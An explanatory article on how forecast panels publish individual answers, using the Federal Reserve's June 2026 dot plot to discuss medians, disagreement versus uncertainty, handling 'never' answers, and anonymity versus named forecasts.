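# Publishing individual forecasts: dot plots, medians and dispersion

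## What is published, and how to read a dot plot

Central banks, economic surveys and research groups often ask several people the same question about the future and publish the answers. Many release only a combined figure, while others release every answer, usually without names, alongside a median or other summary. The best-known example comes from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), whose policymakers each state where they think interest rates should be at the end of this year and the years after it. The Fed publishes these views in a chart with one dot per person, usually called the dot plot. Researchers who survey experts about when AI systems will reach a given level of ability now publish their results in much the same way, with a median date and some indication of how widely the answers vary.

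A summary gives readers one number to remember and compare, but it can mislead them badly if they see nothing else. A median date of 2040 can come from a panel whose members all answered between 2039 and 2041, or from one in which half answered 2030, half answered 2050 and nobody answered 2040.

### The basic terms

Suppose a publisher asks five economists what the unemployment rate will be at the end of next year, and they answer 4.0, 4.1, 4.3, 4.4 and 5.2 percent. The five economists are the *panel*. Each answer is an *individual forecast*, because it is one person's view and has not been combined with the others. It is also a *point forecast*, because it is a single number.

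The economists could also have given a *probability distribution*, which spreads a forecaster's belief over all the possible outcomes. For example, a forecaster might see a 20 percent chance that unemployment ends below 4.0 percent, a 50 percent chance that it ends between 4.0 and 4.5, and a 30 percent chance that it ends higher. Some surveys ask for both single estimates and distributions. In June 2026 the New York Fed (2026), one of the Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks, asked its respondents for single estimates and for probability distributions for growth, unemployment and inflation.

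The *median* is the middle forecast when all of them stand in order, here 4.3 percent. With an even number of forecasts it is the average of the two middle ones, so if the economist at 5.2 dropped out, the median of the remaining four would be 4.2. The *interquartile range* is the span that holds the middle half of the forecasts, here 4.1 to 4.4. (Statisticians use several slightly different rules for finding its ends, and in a panel this small the choice of rule can move them.)

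*Disagreement*, also called dispersion, is how far the panel members' forecasts differ from one another. The five economists' forecasts are 1.2 percentage points apart from lowest to highest. *Individual uncertainty* is how wide one forecaster's probability distribution is. An economist who puts an 80 percent chance on unemployment between 4.2 and 4.4 percent is much surer than one who puts the same chance on 3.5 to 5.5 percent, though both might answer 4.3 if asked for one number. So five economists who all answer 4.3 have no disagreement, but each may still be very unsure. A chart of point forecasts shows disagreement but not individual uncertainty.

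### The dots of June 2026

The Fed publishes its Summary of Economic Projections (SEP) every quarter. The SEP covers growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, which is the short-term interest rate the Fed steers. The dot plot is the page of the SEP that shows the projections for that rate.

The panel is the nineteen participants in meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, where the Fed sets interest rates. They are the seven members of the Board of Governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, describes the procedure in *Improving Fed communications* (Bernanke, 2025), which proposes changing it. Only twelve participants vote at any given meeting, but all nineteen may submit projections. They submit them a few days before the meeting, after seeing the staff's forecast, and can revise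 their numbers at the meeting but rarely do. Saphir reported for Reuters that the June 2026 chart had 18 submissions because the new chair, Kevin Warsh, gave none.

The chart has a vertical interest-rate scale and four columns. In June 2026 the columns stood for the ends of 2026, 2027 and 2028 and for "the longer run". The longer-run column shows where each participant expects the rate to settle if no further shocks hit the economy. One of the 18 participants gave no projections for 2028, so that column has 17 dots. Where several participants chose the same rate, their dots sit side by side, and a dot's horizontal position within its column has no meaning.

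Each dot is one participant's judgement of the *appropriate* rate. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which reprints the June SEP, defines appropriate policy as the path that the participant thinks most likely to produce good results for employment and prices, as he or she interprets the Fed's legal mandate. For growth, unemployment and inflation, participants give the outcome they think most likely. A rate dot is closer to a statement of what the participant would do if the economy went as he or she expects, so it is a forecast of the interest rate only in a loose sense.

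The heights look oddly precise, and there is a simple reason. The Fed sets a target range a quarter of a percentage point wide, and a dot marks the middle of the range, rounded to the nearest eighth of a point. At the June meeting the Federal Reserve (2026) left its range at 3.50 to 3.75 percent, so a participant who wanted the same range in December appears at 3.625. The column for the end of 2026 contains these 18 dots:

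| Height of dot | Target range it stands for | Number of dots | Net change from the June range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.375% | 4.25–4.50% | 1 | three quarter-point rises |
| 4.125% | 4.00–4.25% | 5 | two rises |
| 3.875% | 3.75–4.00% | 3 | one rise |
| 3.625% | 3.50–3.75% | 8 | none |
| 3.375% | 3.25–3.50% | 1 | one cut |

The counts come from the financial news site investingLive (2026), and the newsletter *Weekly Update* got the same ones. Both counted marks on the same picture, so their agreement mainly rules out careless errors. The Fed's own table is a better check. Its range for the end of 2026, 3.4 to 4.4 percent, matches the lowest and highest dots after rounding. The table also gives a *central tendency*, which is the range left after the Fed drops the three highest and three lowest projections. Without the dots at 4.375 and 3.375, two of those at 4.125 and two of those at 3.625,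 the remaining twelve run from 3.625 to 4.125, which matches the table's 3.6 to 4.1 after rounding. The published median, 3.8, also fits the counts.

However, other lists of forecasts would produce the same table. If one participant's forecast moved from 4.125 to 3.875, the range, the central tendency and the median would stay the same, and only the dot plot would show the change.

Eight of the 18 participants, the largest group at any one rate, wanted no change by December. Nine were above the current range and one was below it, so neither no change nor a rise had a majority. The dots also show only the position at the end of the year. A participant at 3.625 might have had in mind a rise in the summer and a cut in the autumn.

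Traders usually start by comparing the chart with the previous one. In March, by investingLive's count, seven participants wanted no change by the end of 2026, seven wanted one cut, and five wanted two to four. None of the 19 dots was above the current range, but in June nine of 18 were. The yield on two-year US government bonds rose by 0.084 percentage points on the day of the June release, but the Fed published its policy statement at the same time, so nobody can attribute the rise to the dots alone.

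Policymakers have since raised the range to 3.75–4.00 percent and published a newer chart, which shows far less disagreement. Reuters reported in *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026) that 16 of 18 participants expected a rise before the end of the year and two expected none. The June column is more useful for learning to read a dot plot because its dots do not cluster around a single rate.

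### What the chart leaves out

A dot plot does not name the participants or show which of them vote. The June decision to leave rates alone passed by 12 votes to 0, though participants at the meeting differed by as much as a full percentage point on where rates should be six months later. A reader cannot tell how much of that gap was between voters.

Nor can anyone follow a person from one column to the next. The Fed issues a version of each chart for readers who cannot use the picture, and it consists of a plain table of counts, which is all the information the dots hold. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) for June of that year, one participant is at 2.625 percent for the end of 2026 and two are at 2.625 for the end of 2027. Whether the first is one of the other two is anybody's guess. (The same table has a small oddity that puzzles newcomers. In the longer-run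 column eight of the 19 dots are at 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 or 3.75, none of which is the middle of a target range of the usual kind. Participants there are naming a resting level for the economy, and some of them prefer a rounder number.)

The missing links between variables matter more. As Bernanke points out, the SEP reports each variable separately, and participants neither share a set of assumptions nor publish their own. In June 2026, one participant projected inflation of 4.1 percent for the year and another projected 2.7 percent. If the participant who projected 4.1 percent also had the highest rate dot, that dot reflects a gloomier view of inflation. If not, it may reflect a stricter view of how the Fed should respond to the same inflation outlook. The dots look the same in either case, so readers can't tell which disagreement they reflect.

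Last, the dots do not show how uncertain each participant is. The 2028 dots run from 2.9 to 3.9 percent, a spread of one percentage point. According to the error table that the Federal Reserve prints with the projections, past forecasts of short-term interest rates that far ahead have typically missed by 2.3 points in either direction. This implies a band 4.6 points wide, with about a 70 percent chance of containing the actual rate. The Fed warns that the comparison is imperfect, because the dots are judgements about appropriate policy. Even so, anyone who reads the spread of the dots as the range of likely interest rates will be far too confident. For growth, unemployment and inflation, the SEP gives a rough check by counting how many participants think their uncertainty is higher or lower than the norm of the past 20 years, but it has no such count for the interest rate.

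### How the Fed came to publish dots

The Fed began releasing economic projections twice a year in 1979. In November 2007 it replaced them with the *Summary of Economic Projections* (SEP), released four times a year (Federal Reserve, 2007). The first edition, for October 2007, gave central tendencies and ranges for growth, unemployment and inflation, but no medians and nothing on interest rates. Its projections extended to 2010 and were given in tenths of a point, whereas the June 2007 projections printed beside them stopped at 2008 and were given in quarters of a point. In *The U.S. Economy and Monetary Policy* (San Francisco Fed, 2007), Janet Yellen, then the bank's president, said the new projections would convey the diversity of views on the Committee as well as the central tendency, and would add judgements about uncertainty and risk.

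The Committee added interest-rate dots to its published projections in January 2012. That same year it tried to agree on a single collective forecast, like those most other large central banks publish, and gave up. Bernanke, then the chair, attributes the failure mostly to the logistics of getting nineteen people, spread across the country and with different ideas of how the economy works, to settle on one forecast within a two-day meeting. In that sense, the individual projections are a fallback. Medians came later, and appear in the tables with the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2015) for September of that year. In the early years of the dot plot, readers had to find the middle dot themselves.

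### Who else publishes this way

The Bank of Japan comes closest in Bernanke's comparison. It publishes the medians of its policymakers' projections for output and inflation, but not for interest rates, and has them all assume the path of rates that financial markets expect. The Bank of Korea publishes a dot chart of its board members' views on interest rates, in which one member places several dots. The Philadelphia Fed runs a Survey of Professional Forecasters, mostly economists outside government, and releases the medians and a file of individual answers under code numbers. The European Central Bank runs a survey of the same name for the euro area and also releases summary figures and anonymised individual answers. Panels that forecast AI progress usually publish a median date or probability with some measure of spread, and a few also publish the individual answers.

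### The publisher's decisions

These publishers have made different choices, and anyone starting a new panel has to make the same ones, in roughly this order:

1. What to ask each forecaster for. The Fed asks for the rate that each participant thinks right. It could have asked for the rate each expects, or for a full probability distribution, and would have got a different chart.
2. Whether to publish names, code numbers or neither. A code number would let readers join up the columns of the dot plot, and would also make it easier to work out who is who.
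3. Which number to put at the centre, and by what rule to compute it.
4. How to report disagreement and individual uncertainty so that readers do not take one for the other.
5. How to draw the result. Dots are one option among several, and people misread all of them to some extent.
6. Whether the centre or the spread comes first, in the headline and on the page. At the Fed this is a live matter, since a formal review of its communications has left the future of the projections uncertain, as Reuters reported in September 2026.

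Forecasts about AI have all six of these problems and some others. Every Fed participant can give a number for the interest rate at the end of 2028, because there will be a rate on that date. But a panel asked when AI systems will match human experts at some task may include people who think the answer is never, and they have no date to plot. Those who do have a date may be picturing different events, unless the publisher has specified beforehand exactly what would count as the task being done.

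## What to ask each forecaster for

Before the Fed's June 2026 meeting, Duke University (2026) asked former Fed officials and staff what interest rate would be appropriate at the end of the year, and where the median dot for that rate would fall in the Fed's own chart. The panel's answers were 3.84 percent and 3.60 percent, so it favoured a rate about a quarter of a point higher than the one it thought current policymakers would favour. (The panel guessed low, as the median dot was 3.8 percent.) The survey needed both questions because neither answer could be worked out from the other.

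The question also limits how a publisher can summarise the answers. For most questions, the New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026) gives the median answer and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Where respondents supply a probability distribution, it gives the average probability for each outcome. A publisher can calculate a single number from a distribution later, but not the reverse.

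### One number or a whole distribution

Suppose an economist thinks inflation next year will probably be mild, but worries that a war could cut off oil supplies. She gives these chances:

| Inflation next year | 2% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose a forecaster's most likely value for inflation, the *mode*, is 2 percent. Her median is 3 percent, because she sees a 40 percent chance of a lower figure and a 40 percent chance of a higher one. Her mean, the average of all outcomes weighted by their chances, is 4 percent. Any of the three would be an honest answer to "What inflation do you expect?" If she answers 2 and a colleague with the same beliefs answers 4, the chart will wrongly suggest that they disagree by two percentage points.

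The three numbers suit different uses. The mode has the best chance of being exactly right. The median divides the probability in half, and it would stay at 3 if her worst case were 20 percent inflation instead of 10. The mean would rise to 5, which makes it the most useful of the three to a pension fund whose costs go up with inflation. The mode can also change sharply when the forecaster's view changes only slightly. If the economist moved 11 points of probability from 2 percent inflation to 6 percent, her mode would go from 2 to 6, but her mean would rise only from 4.0 to 4.4.

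For growth, unemployment and inflation, the Federal Reserve asks for the mode. This is easy to give, since most people can describe their main scenario without arithmetic. Bernanke objects that the mode draws attention to each participant's central path and plays down uncertainty, which matters a great deal in setting interest rates. A modal forecast leaves out every scenario less likely than the main one. He adds that if the Fed's guidance made a very bad outcome less likely, the projections might hardly change. In the example above, a policy that turned the 10 percent outcome into a 6 percent one would lower the economist's mean from 4.0 to 3.6 and leave her mode at 2.

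A forecaster's "most likely" figure can also have less than an even chance of being right. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Warsh told reporters in June that his colleagues' modal forecasts were only more likely than their other scenarios, and not "more likely than not". The economist above, for example, sees a 60 percent chance that her most likely figure will be wrong.

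Asking for a full distribution avoids having to choose among the three numbers and makes it possible to check whether people's single predictions match their stated probabilities. The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects both, and Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared them for growth and inflation in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*. Forecasters in the survey divide their probability among intervals, which does not give an exact centre. When a forecaster had used three or more intervals, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the probabilities and calculated the centre from it. The centre was usually close to the same person's single prediction. When the two differed, the single prediction tended to be more optimistic, with higher growth or lower inflation.

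A forecaster who reports the mode will seem optimistic whenever the bad outcomes form a long tail, as the economist above would if she answered 2 percent. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Engelberg and colleagues found that point predictions tended to be optimistic compared with the forecasters' own modes and medians as well as their means. They concluded that organisations should ask for probabilities instead of point predictions and calculate the central forecast themselves.

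Clements (2012), in *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?*, disagreed. He accepted the finding and noted that other researchers had seen much the same pattern in surveys run by the European Central Bank and the Bank of England. But in earlier work on the US survey, he had found that the single predictions had smaller squared errors than the centres of the distributions. This is odd, because the mean of a distribution is the number with the smallest expected squared error. If the probabilities matched what forecasters believed, their means should have been hard to beat.

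Clements used 169 quarterly surveys from the end of 1968 to the end of 2010, though the growth data began only in 1981. He tested whether each forecaster gave more weight to new data, and less to the long-run average, as the end of the forecast year approached. The single predictions roughly followed this pattern, but the means of the distributions did not. This may be because forecasters produce the two answers separately and take less care over the probabilities. Many rely more on judgement than on a model that would generate both together. In one panel of US forecasters, 51 percent named judgement as their most important technique. Alternatively, researchers may distort the distributions when they fit curves to them, though Clements got broadly the same results with several kinds of curve. He argued that surveys should keep asking for single predictions whichever explanation is right.

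His evidence comes from economists forecasting growth and inflation over short periods, who soon find out how accurate they were. They also know that readers can check a single prediction more easily than a list of probabilities, so they have a reason to take more care with the single prediction. It may have less of an advantage where nobody has a track record.

Some evidence suggests that asking each forecaster for a distribution can improve the panel's combined forecast. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed the answers of 530 experts on 580 quantities from their own fields. The medians of the experts' combined distributions were better point predictions than combinations of their individual medians. A publisher can calculate the median of a combined distribution only if it has asked for distributions.

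A reasonable compromise is to ask each forecaster for three figures: a low one that the outcome has a 10 percent chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The middle figure is a point prediction with a stated meaning, and the outer two show roughly how unsure the forecaster is. Giving three figures takes less work than filling in ten intervals, though it would miss some of the detail in the economist's table.

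### Shared assumptions or each forecaster's own

Interest rates affect inflation and growth, so anyone forecasting those has to assume something about interest rates. Each Fed participant assumes the policy they think appropriate, while policymakers at the Bank of Japan all assume the path that financial markets expect.

With personal assumptions, two dots can differ for quite separate reasons. Suppose three participants agree that a rate of 3.125 percent is right when inflation is at the Fed's 2 percent target. Each then adds something for every percentage point by which they expect inflation to exceed the target:

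| Participant | Expected inflation | Added for each point above 2% | Rate dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.5 points | 4.125% |
| B | 3% | 0.5 points | 3.625% |
| C | 3% | 1 point | 4.125% |

A and B would respond to inflation in the same way, but their dots differ because A has a gloomier outlook. C shares B's outlook but prefers a stricter policy, so their dots differ too. A and C are side by side on the chart even though they disagree about both the outlook and the policy response.

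Publishing each participant's inflation forecast next to their rate dot would help separate outlook from preference, but not fully, because the forecast may already include the effect of the rates that participant prefers. Two participants could both forecast 2 percent inflation for 2028, one because she expects a calm economy and the other because he expects high rates to have brought inflation down.

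If everyone assumes the same path for interest rates, differences in policy preference no longer affect the inflation forecasts. But the answers then don't show what rates policymakers want, because the publisher has supplied them. Panel members may also think the assumed path is wrong, in which case their forecasts describe a future they don't expect. Bernanke's 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England found several occasions when a path based on market prices had produced forecasts that did not fairly reflect the policy committee's views, and had confused the public. Market prices also include compensation for risk, and they can be out of date by the time a forecast is finished. A shared path for interest rates also leaves other assumptions open, so members may still have different energy prices in mind.

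A publisher that wants to find out what policymakers would do has to let them use their own policy assumptions. If it wants to compare their views of the economy, it should give them all the same policy path. In either case it can ask them to write down the assumptions that mattered most. Fed participants already submit short written answers about what shaped their outlooks and rate projections, but the Fed releases them only after five years.

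Neither approach shows what rate a participant thinks the Fed will set. As Bernanke points out, that may differ from the rate the participant considers appropriate, since the committee may not adopt the policy that participant prefers. A publisher that wants both the expected rate and the preferred rate has to ask each participant for both.

### When to collect answers, and whether people may change them

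Fed participants rarely change their numbers at the meeting, so the chart published afterwards mostly shows what they thought before it. In December 2024 the Fed cut its rate even though the projections showed higher growth and higher inflation than the previous set, which are usually reasons not to cut. Bernanke says the two could be reconciled, for instance if participants thought rates were still high enough to restrain the economy. But readers could hardly have worked that out from the projections. He suggests setting aside about fifteen minutes at the end of the meeting's first day for participants to revise their numbers. Bank of Japan policymakers make their forecasts as part of the discussion.

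After a discussion, forecasts can draw on what panel members have learned from one another. But members may also move towards the chair, or towards whoever sounded most confident, and then the dots bunch together without anyone having learned anything. The final answers alone will not reveal which of these happened. Forecasts made beforehand are more independent, so a mistake by one person is less likely to turn up in everyone's numbers. (At the Fed this independence is only partial, because all the participants have read the same staff forecast.)

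A publisher with time for two rounds can collect forecasts before any discussion, show them to the panel, allow revisions and keep both sets. If the spread narrows, readers can at least see that it narrowed after the forecasters had seen one another's answers. The second round takes more of the panel's time, and some forecasters may drop out.

The length of the collection period also matters. The New York Fed sent out its June 2026 survey on 3 June and had the answers by 8 June. If a survey stays open for a month and new inflation figures come out halfway through, only some respondents will have seen them, and the chart will show that difference in information as disagreement. Publishers should keep the period short and print the dates. Fed participants treat their dots as provisional. Warsh joked in June that they had submitted the dots in pencil, and said they didn't feel bound by them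 six weeks or even six days later.

### Refusals, partial answers and "never"

Warsh said he submitted no dot because he does not find it helpful in conducting policy. The Fed's minutes, reprinted in TrendMacro's *Data Insights* (2026), state that "almost all participants" submitted projections. The St. Louis Fed gave the exact count, 18 of 19, in the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) and named Warsh as the one missing.

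The exact count matters because a dot from Warsh would have moved the median. With 18 dots, the median for the end of 2026 was 3.75 percent, halfway between the ninth dot at 3.625 and the tenth at 3.875. Nobody had chosen that rate, which the Fed published as 3.8. If he had placed a dot at 3.625 or lower, the median would have been 3.625, meaning no change by December, while a dot at 3.875 or higher would have made it 3.875, meaning one rise.

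Partial answers cause a similar problem. One Fed participant gave no projections for 2028, and some of Duke University's respondents skipped questions. Suppose five people forecast 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9 and 4.0 percent for next year and expect no change the year after, but the two with the highest forecasts leave the second year blank. The median falls from 3.5 to 3.2, and readers will think the panel expects a decline. The publisher should keep the answers it has, leave the gaps empty and print the number of answers beside each median. It can also recalculate the first year's median from only the people who answered for both years.

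"Never" needs different treatment, because it is a forecast. Suppose seven economists say when the Fed will next cut its target range to 0–0.25 percent, where it stood for years after the 2008 financial crisis. Five of them answer 2028, 2030, 2033, 2038 and 2050, and two answer "never". If the publisher treats "never" as a blank, the median of the remaining five is 2033. If it places "never" after every date, the median of all seven is 2038. Leaving out the two sceptics makes the panel look five years more confident that the cut is coming soon. If four of the seven had said "never", the median would be "never", and the publisher should print that instead of a date. (Asking for the chance of a cut by 2040 avoids the difficulty, since a sceptic can answer zero.)

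The form should have separate boxes for "never", "no view" and "object to the exercise". A forecaster who leaves the line blank may have no view or may object, as Warsh did.

### A model question

For the question about near-zero interest rates, a publisher could write:

> When will the Federal Reserve next set its target range at 0–0.25 percent? Assume that it keeps its 2 percent inflation target. Make your own assumptions about everything else, and write down the one that matters most to your answer. Give the years by which you see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that this will have happened. If you think the chance will never reach one of these levels, write "never" on that line. Please answer between 1 and 5 March without discussing the question with other panel members. On 8 March we will send you all the answers, without names, and you may change yours until 12 March. We will publish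 the final answers and say how many people changed theirs. If you leave a line blank, tick "no view" or "prefer not to answer". We will report how many people ticked each box. We will leave blank lines out of the medians and count "never" as later than any year.

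## Names, identifiers or anonymity

The model question includes a promise that panel members' answers will appear without names. The publisher could still give each person a permanent code number, release the names years later, or print the answers as unlabelled dots, so that nobody can link one person's answers. It could also drop the promise and print names beside the forecasts, as the American newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators does with its business economists.

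A chart of unlabeled dots doesn't show who made each forecast or whether individual members changed theirs since the last chart. Suppose three panel members forecast an interest rate in March, and the chart has dots at 3, 3 and 4 percent. The June chart is identical. Perhaps nobody changed their forecast, or perhaps two members did, with the one at 4 moving to 3 and one of the others moving to 4. Labeling each member's dots with the same code number in every chart would show which happened.

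| What the publisher releases | Do one person's forecasts fit together? | Has that person changed their mind? | How accurate has that person been? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names at once | Readers can check | Readers can check | Readers can check, by name |
| Names after a delay | Only after the delay | Only after the delay | Only after the delay, by name |
| A lasting code number | Readers can check | Readers can check | Readers can check, by number |
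| Unlinked dots | No | No | No |

Forecasters may answer more honestly when their names are hidden, because nobody can praise or blame them. Dean Croushore made this argument for the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey in 1993, in a passage that Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013) quote in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. An economist who expects 5 percent growth can report it without feeling pressure to conform. Croushore also noted that some economists think anonymity makes forecasters careless, because they can't take credit for a good forecast or be blamed for a bad one.

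### Why a named forecaster might shade an answer

If common knowledge in a forecaster's field points to growth of 2 percent, her own research points to 4, and she trusts the two equally, her honest forecast is 3. More generally, the weight on her own research is its precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes what she would forecast if she cared about something besides accuracy.

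Suppose she wants clients to think her research is good. When the growth figure comes out, they will work out from her forecast what her research showed and compare that with the figure. Her research pointed to 4, but she expects growth of 3, so she wants clients to believe it pointed to 3. An honest forecaster whose research pointed to 3 would forecast 2.5, so she forecasts 2.5, which is closer to the common view than what she believes. Clients who understand this will allow for it, and shading her forecast will no longer help her. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts are then no longer biased towards the common view, but they carry less information than honest ones would.

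Now suppose a magazine gives a prize to whoever's forecast is closest. Many rivals will be near the common view, so if growth turns out close to 2, she will probably have to share the prize or lose it. She does better by relying on her own research and forecasting, say, 3.5. Her beliefs are the same in all three cases, but her dot could be at 2.5, 3 or 3.5.

### Evidence from business economists

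Business publications have run contests roughly like this. Blue Chip holds an annual dinner for the previous year's most accurate forecaster, and *Business Week* printed the winner's photograph. Reporters had little reason to embarrass the worst performer, so a bold forecast could win a lot of publicity with little risk.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked how such a prize would affect a panel whose members all agree. Suppose twenty forecasters see a 50 percent chance of 2 percent growth, a 25 percent chance of 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 3 percent. Those who are right share publicity worth $1,000. If all twenty forecast 2 percent, each can expect $25. The first to switch to 3 percent can expect $250, because she would have the prize to herself. Forecasters keep switching until ten forecast 2 percent, five forecast 1 percent and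 five forecast 3 percent, at which point each can expect $50. A chart of their forecasts would show disagreement even though all twenty hold the same beliefs about growth.

Employers who use forecasts for their own planning care more about accuracy, which gives their economists a reason to stay closer to the average. The model therefore predicts that forecasters who depend most on publicity will be furthest from it. In the working-paper version, Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of annual growth that 129 named firms gave Blue Chip between 1976 and 1995. Economists at industrial corporations were on average 0.37 percentage points away from the consensus, Blue Chip's average forecast. Independent forecasters, many of them consultants, were 0.82 points away, and banks, econometric modelling firms and securities firms were in between. The type of employer explained about 10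 percent of the variation in distance from the consensus but less than 1 percent of the variation in whether a forecast was above or below it, because the independents' forecasts fell on both sides.

This made most firms' forecasts less accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records. The result fits the model, but every firm in the survey appeared under its own name, so the data can't show what the same economists would have forecast anonymously. Independent consultants may simply hold more unusual views or use cruder models.

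In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found a related pattern in two decades of *Business Week*'s year-end surveys, which named the forecasters. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate. He told *The University of Chicago Magazine* that this happens because employers pay forecasters for their reputation and the clients it brings in.

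Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. We would expect this if publishing forecasters' names caused Lamont's results. But the surveys differ in other ways, and Stark proposed a more general theory of forecasting to explain both sets of results.

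Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen tried to measure the exaggeration directly, using 1,318 growth forecasts from *Business Week* for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their own information a weight of about 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it about 0.13. They point out that overconfidence would look the same in the data, since a forecaster who overrates her own research will give it too much weight whether or not anyone prints her name.

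They also compared the anonymous Philadelphia survey with the named forecasts in *Business Week*. If names cause exaggeration, the anonymous forecasts should be closer together, but they were further apart. According to people in the industry, forecasters often send an anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for public release, because changing them is a nuisance. A publisher that withholds names may therefore still be collecting forecasts that people prepared for the public. There is decent evidence that rewards affect what forecasters publish, but much weaker evidence that removing their names makes them candid.

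### Unnamed policymakers still have an audience

Fed policymakers have a different reason to shade their forecasts, which is to win an argument about interest rates. During the 1990s the Fed published only a range and a central tendency, so outsiders couldn't see individual forecasts. It later released individual forecasts, and the economist David Romer assembled those for 1992 to 1998 in a dataset that leaves out the chair.

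*Strategic forecasting on the FOMC* (Tillmann, 2011) compared the forecasts of voting and non-voting policymakers. Non-voters who favoured higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured lower rates forecast less. Because non-voters can't register a view by voting, they have to persuade the others, and a high inflation forecast is an argument for a rate rise. The forecast could serve this purpose in the meeting even if the public never saw it.

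The earlier *Do FOMC Members Herd?* (Rülke and Tillmann, 2010) tested whether members exaggerated their inflation forecasts. If forecasts above the average of colleagues' forecasts were honest, inflation should have come in below them about half the time. If members had pushed their numbers up for effect, it should have done so more often. Likewise, if members had pushed their numbers down, inflation should have come in above the below-average forecasts more than half the time. On a scale where 0.5 means no exaggeration, non-voters scored 0.64, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.70. Voters scored 0.57, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.65, so their score is compatible with honest forecasting, and the gap between the two groups could be partly chance.

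Overconfidence could again explain this, but it should also affect growth forecasts, where the scores were 0.52 and 0.53. That makes the strategic explanation more likely, at least for non-voters.

Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC*, offers a more innocent explanation. He matched fourteen years of forecasts to votes and found that policymakers who had voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. He thinks they were forecasting what would happen without the rate rise they wanted. Policymakers who switched between the majority and the minority revised their forecasts less than others did. If dissenters had been exaggerating to make a point, one would expect them to have revised sharply when they started to dissent.

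His account doesn't fit well with the Fed's instructions, which tell participants to assume the policy they think appropriate, not the one the committee chose. It also relies on dissenting votes, so it offers little evidence about the non-voters whom Tillmann's result concerns.

### Releasing names years later

All three studies of the Fed depended on individual forecasts that it released long after they were made. The Fed still delays publication, withholding each participant's linked set of projections for five years and the names for ten, according to the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz in *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (Money and Banking, 2026).

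A ten-year delay shields policymakers from immediate press coverage but not from later scrutiny by historians. It is hard to say whether this is enough to keep them candid. In 1993 the Fed decided to publish word-for-word transcripts of its meetings. *Federal Reserve Transcript Publication and Regional Representation* (2010) cites earlier evidence that policymakers then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. Tillmann (2011) found that policymakers, especially non-voters, tended to revise their forecasts too little late in the forecasting process, and that this tendency grew stronger after the Fed became more open in 1994. The Fed also began announcing its rate decisions that year, so the change can't be firmly attributed to the prospect of future readers. Still, these findings give publishers reason not to assume that policymakers ignore a delayed release.

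### Code numbers and their faults

A code number lets readers follow a forecaster without learning who it is. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each member of its panel has one confidential number, used for every variable that person forecasts. The bank never connects numbers to names, but each release thanks recent contributors by name and employer. Codes make a lot of research possible, such as Engelberg and colleagues' comparison of an economist's single prediction with the same economist's probabilities.

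The identification numbers are not fully reliable. The Philadelphia Fed's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers* describes two problems. The first is that in the early surveys, which other organisations ran before the Philadelphia Fed took over in 1990, some forecasters take part, drop out for a long time and then reappear. The Philadelphia Fed suspects that somebody gave an old number to a new person, but it has no paper records from those years to check. The second problem arises when an economist moves to another firm and stays in the survey, because the Philadelphia Fed has to judge whether the forecast was the economist's or the old firm's. If it seems to belong to the firm, the firm keeps the number and the economist gets a new one; otherwise the number moves with her.

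So a long record under one number may combine two people, and one person's record may be split between two numbers. The European Central Bank's survey also numbers its respondents, but many of them are institutions, so a number can stay the same when the economist who fills in the form changes. A new publisher can avoid most of these problems by giving each person one number and each employer another, never reusing either, and recording the date whenever somebody moves. It also has to keep the list matching numbers to names safe for decades, which the organisers of the early American survey apparently did not do.

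### Linking and naming the Fed's dots

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want the Fed to publish a table with one row for each participant, showing that person's rate path beside their forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth. The Fed already collects all of this. They first made the proposal in 2019 and see no good reason for the five-year wait.

Their aim is to let outsiders see the *reaction function*, meaning how policymakers would change interest rates as the economy changes. In the earlier example of three invented participants, A and C had the same rate dot for different reasons. The proposed table would give A and C separate rows, so readers could see that their outlooks differed.

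One release is not enough to measure how strongly a participant responds to expected inflation, though. Suppose that in June she expects 3 percent inflation and wants a rate of 3.625 percent, and in September she expects 4 percent and wants 4.125. If nothing else in her outlook changed, she adds half a point to the rate for each extra point of inflation. Readers can work this out only if the table has names or lasting codes that link her June and September rows.

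In Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces*, which collects their recommendations for Warsh's review of the Fed, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz propose publishing each participant's name with their forecasts. They argue that the public and Congress currently cannot find out whose forecasts are consistently wrong, or whose rate path doesn't fit their own outlook. They concede that naming participants might not improve the projections, but say it would improve the debate about them. They predict that policymakers will resist this proposal more fiercely than any other.

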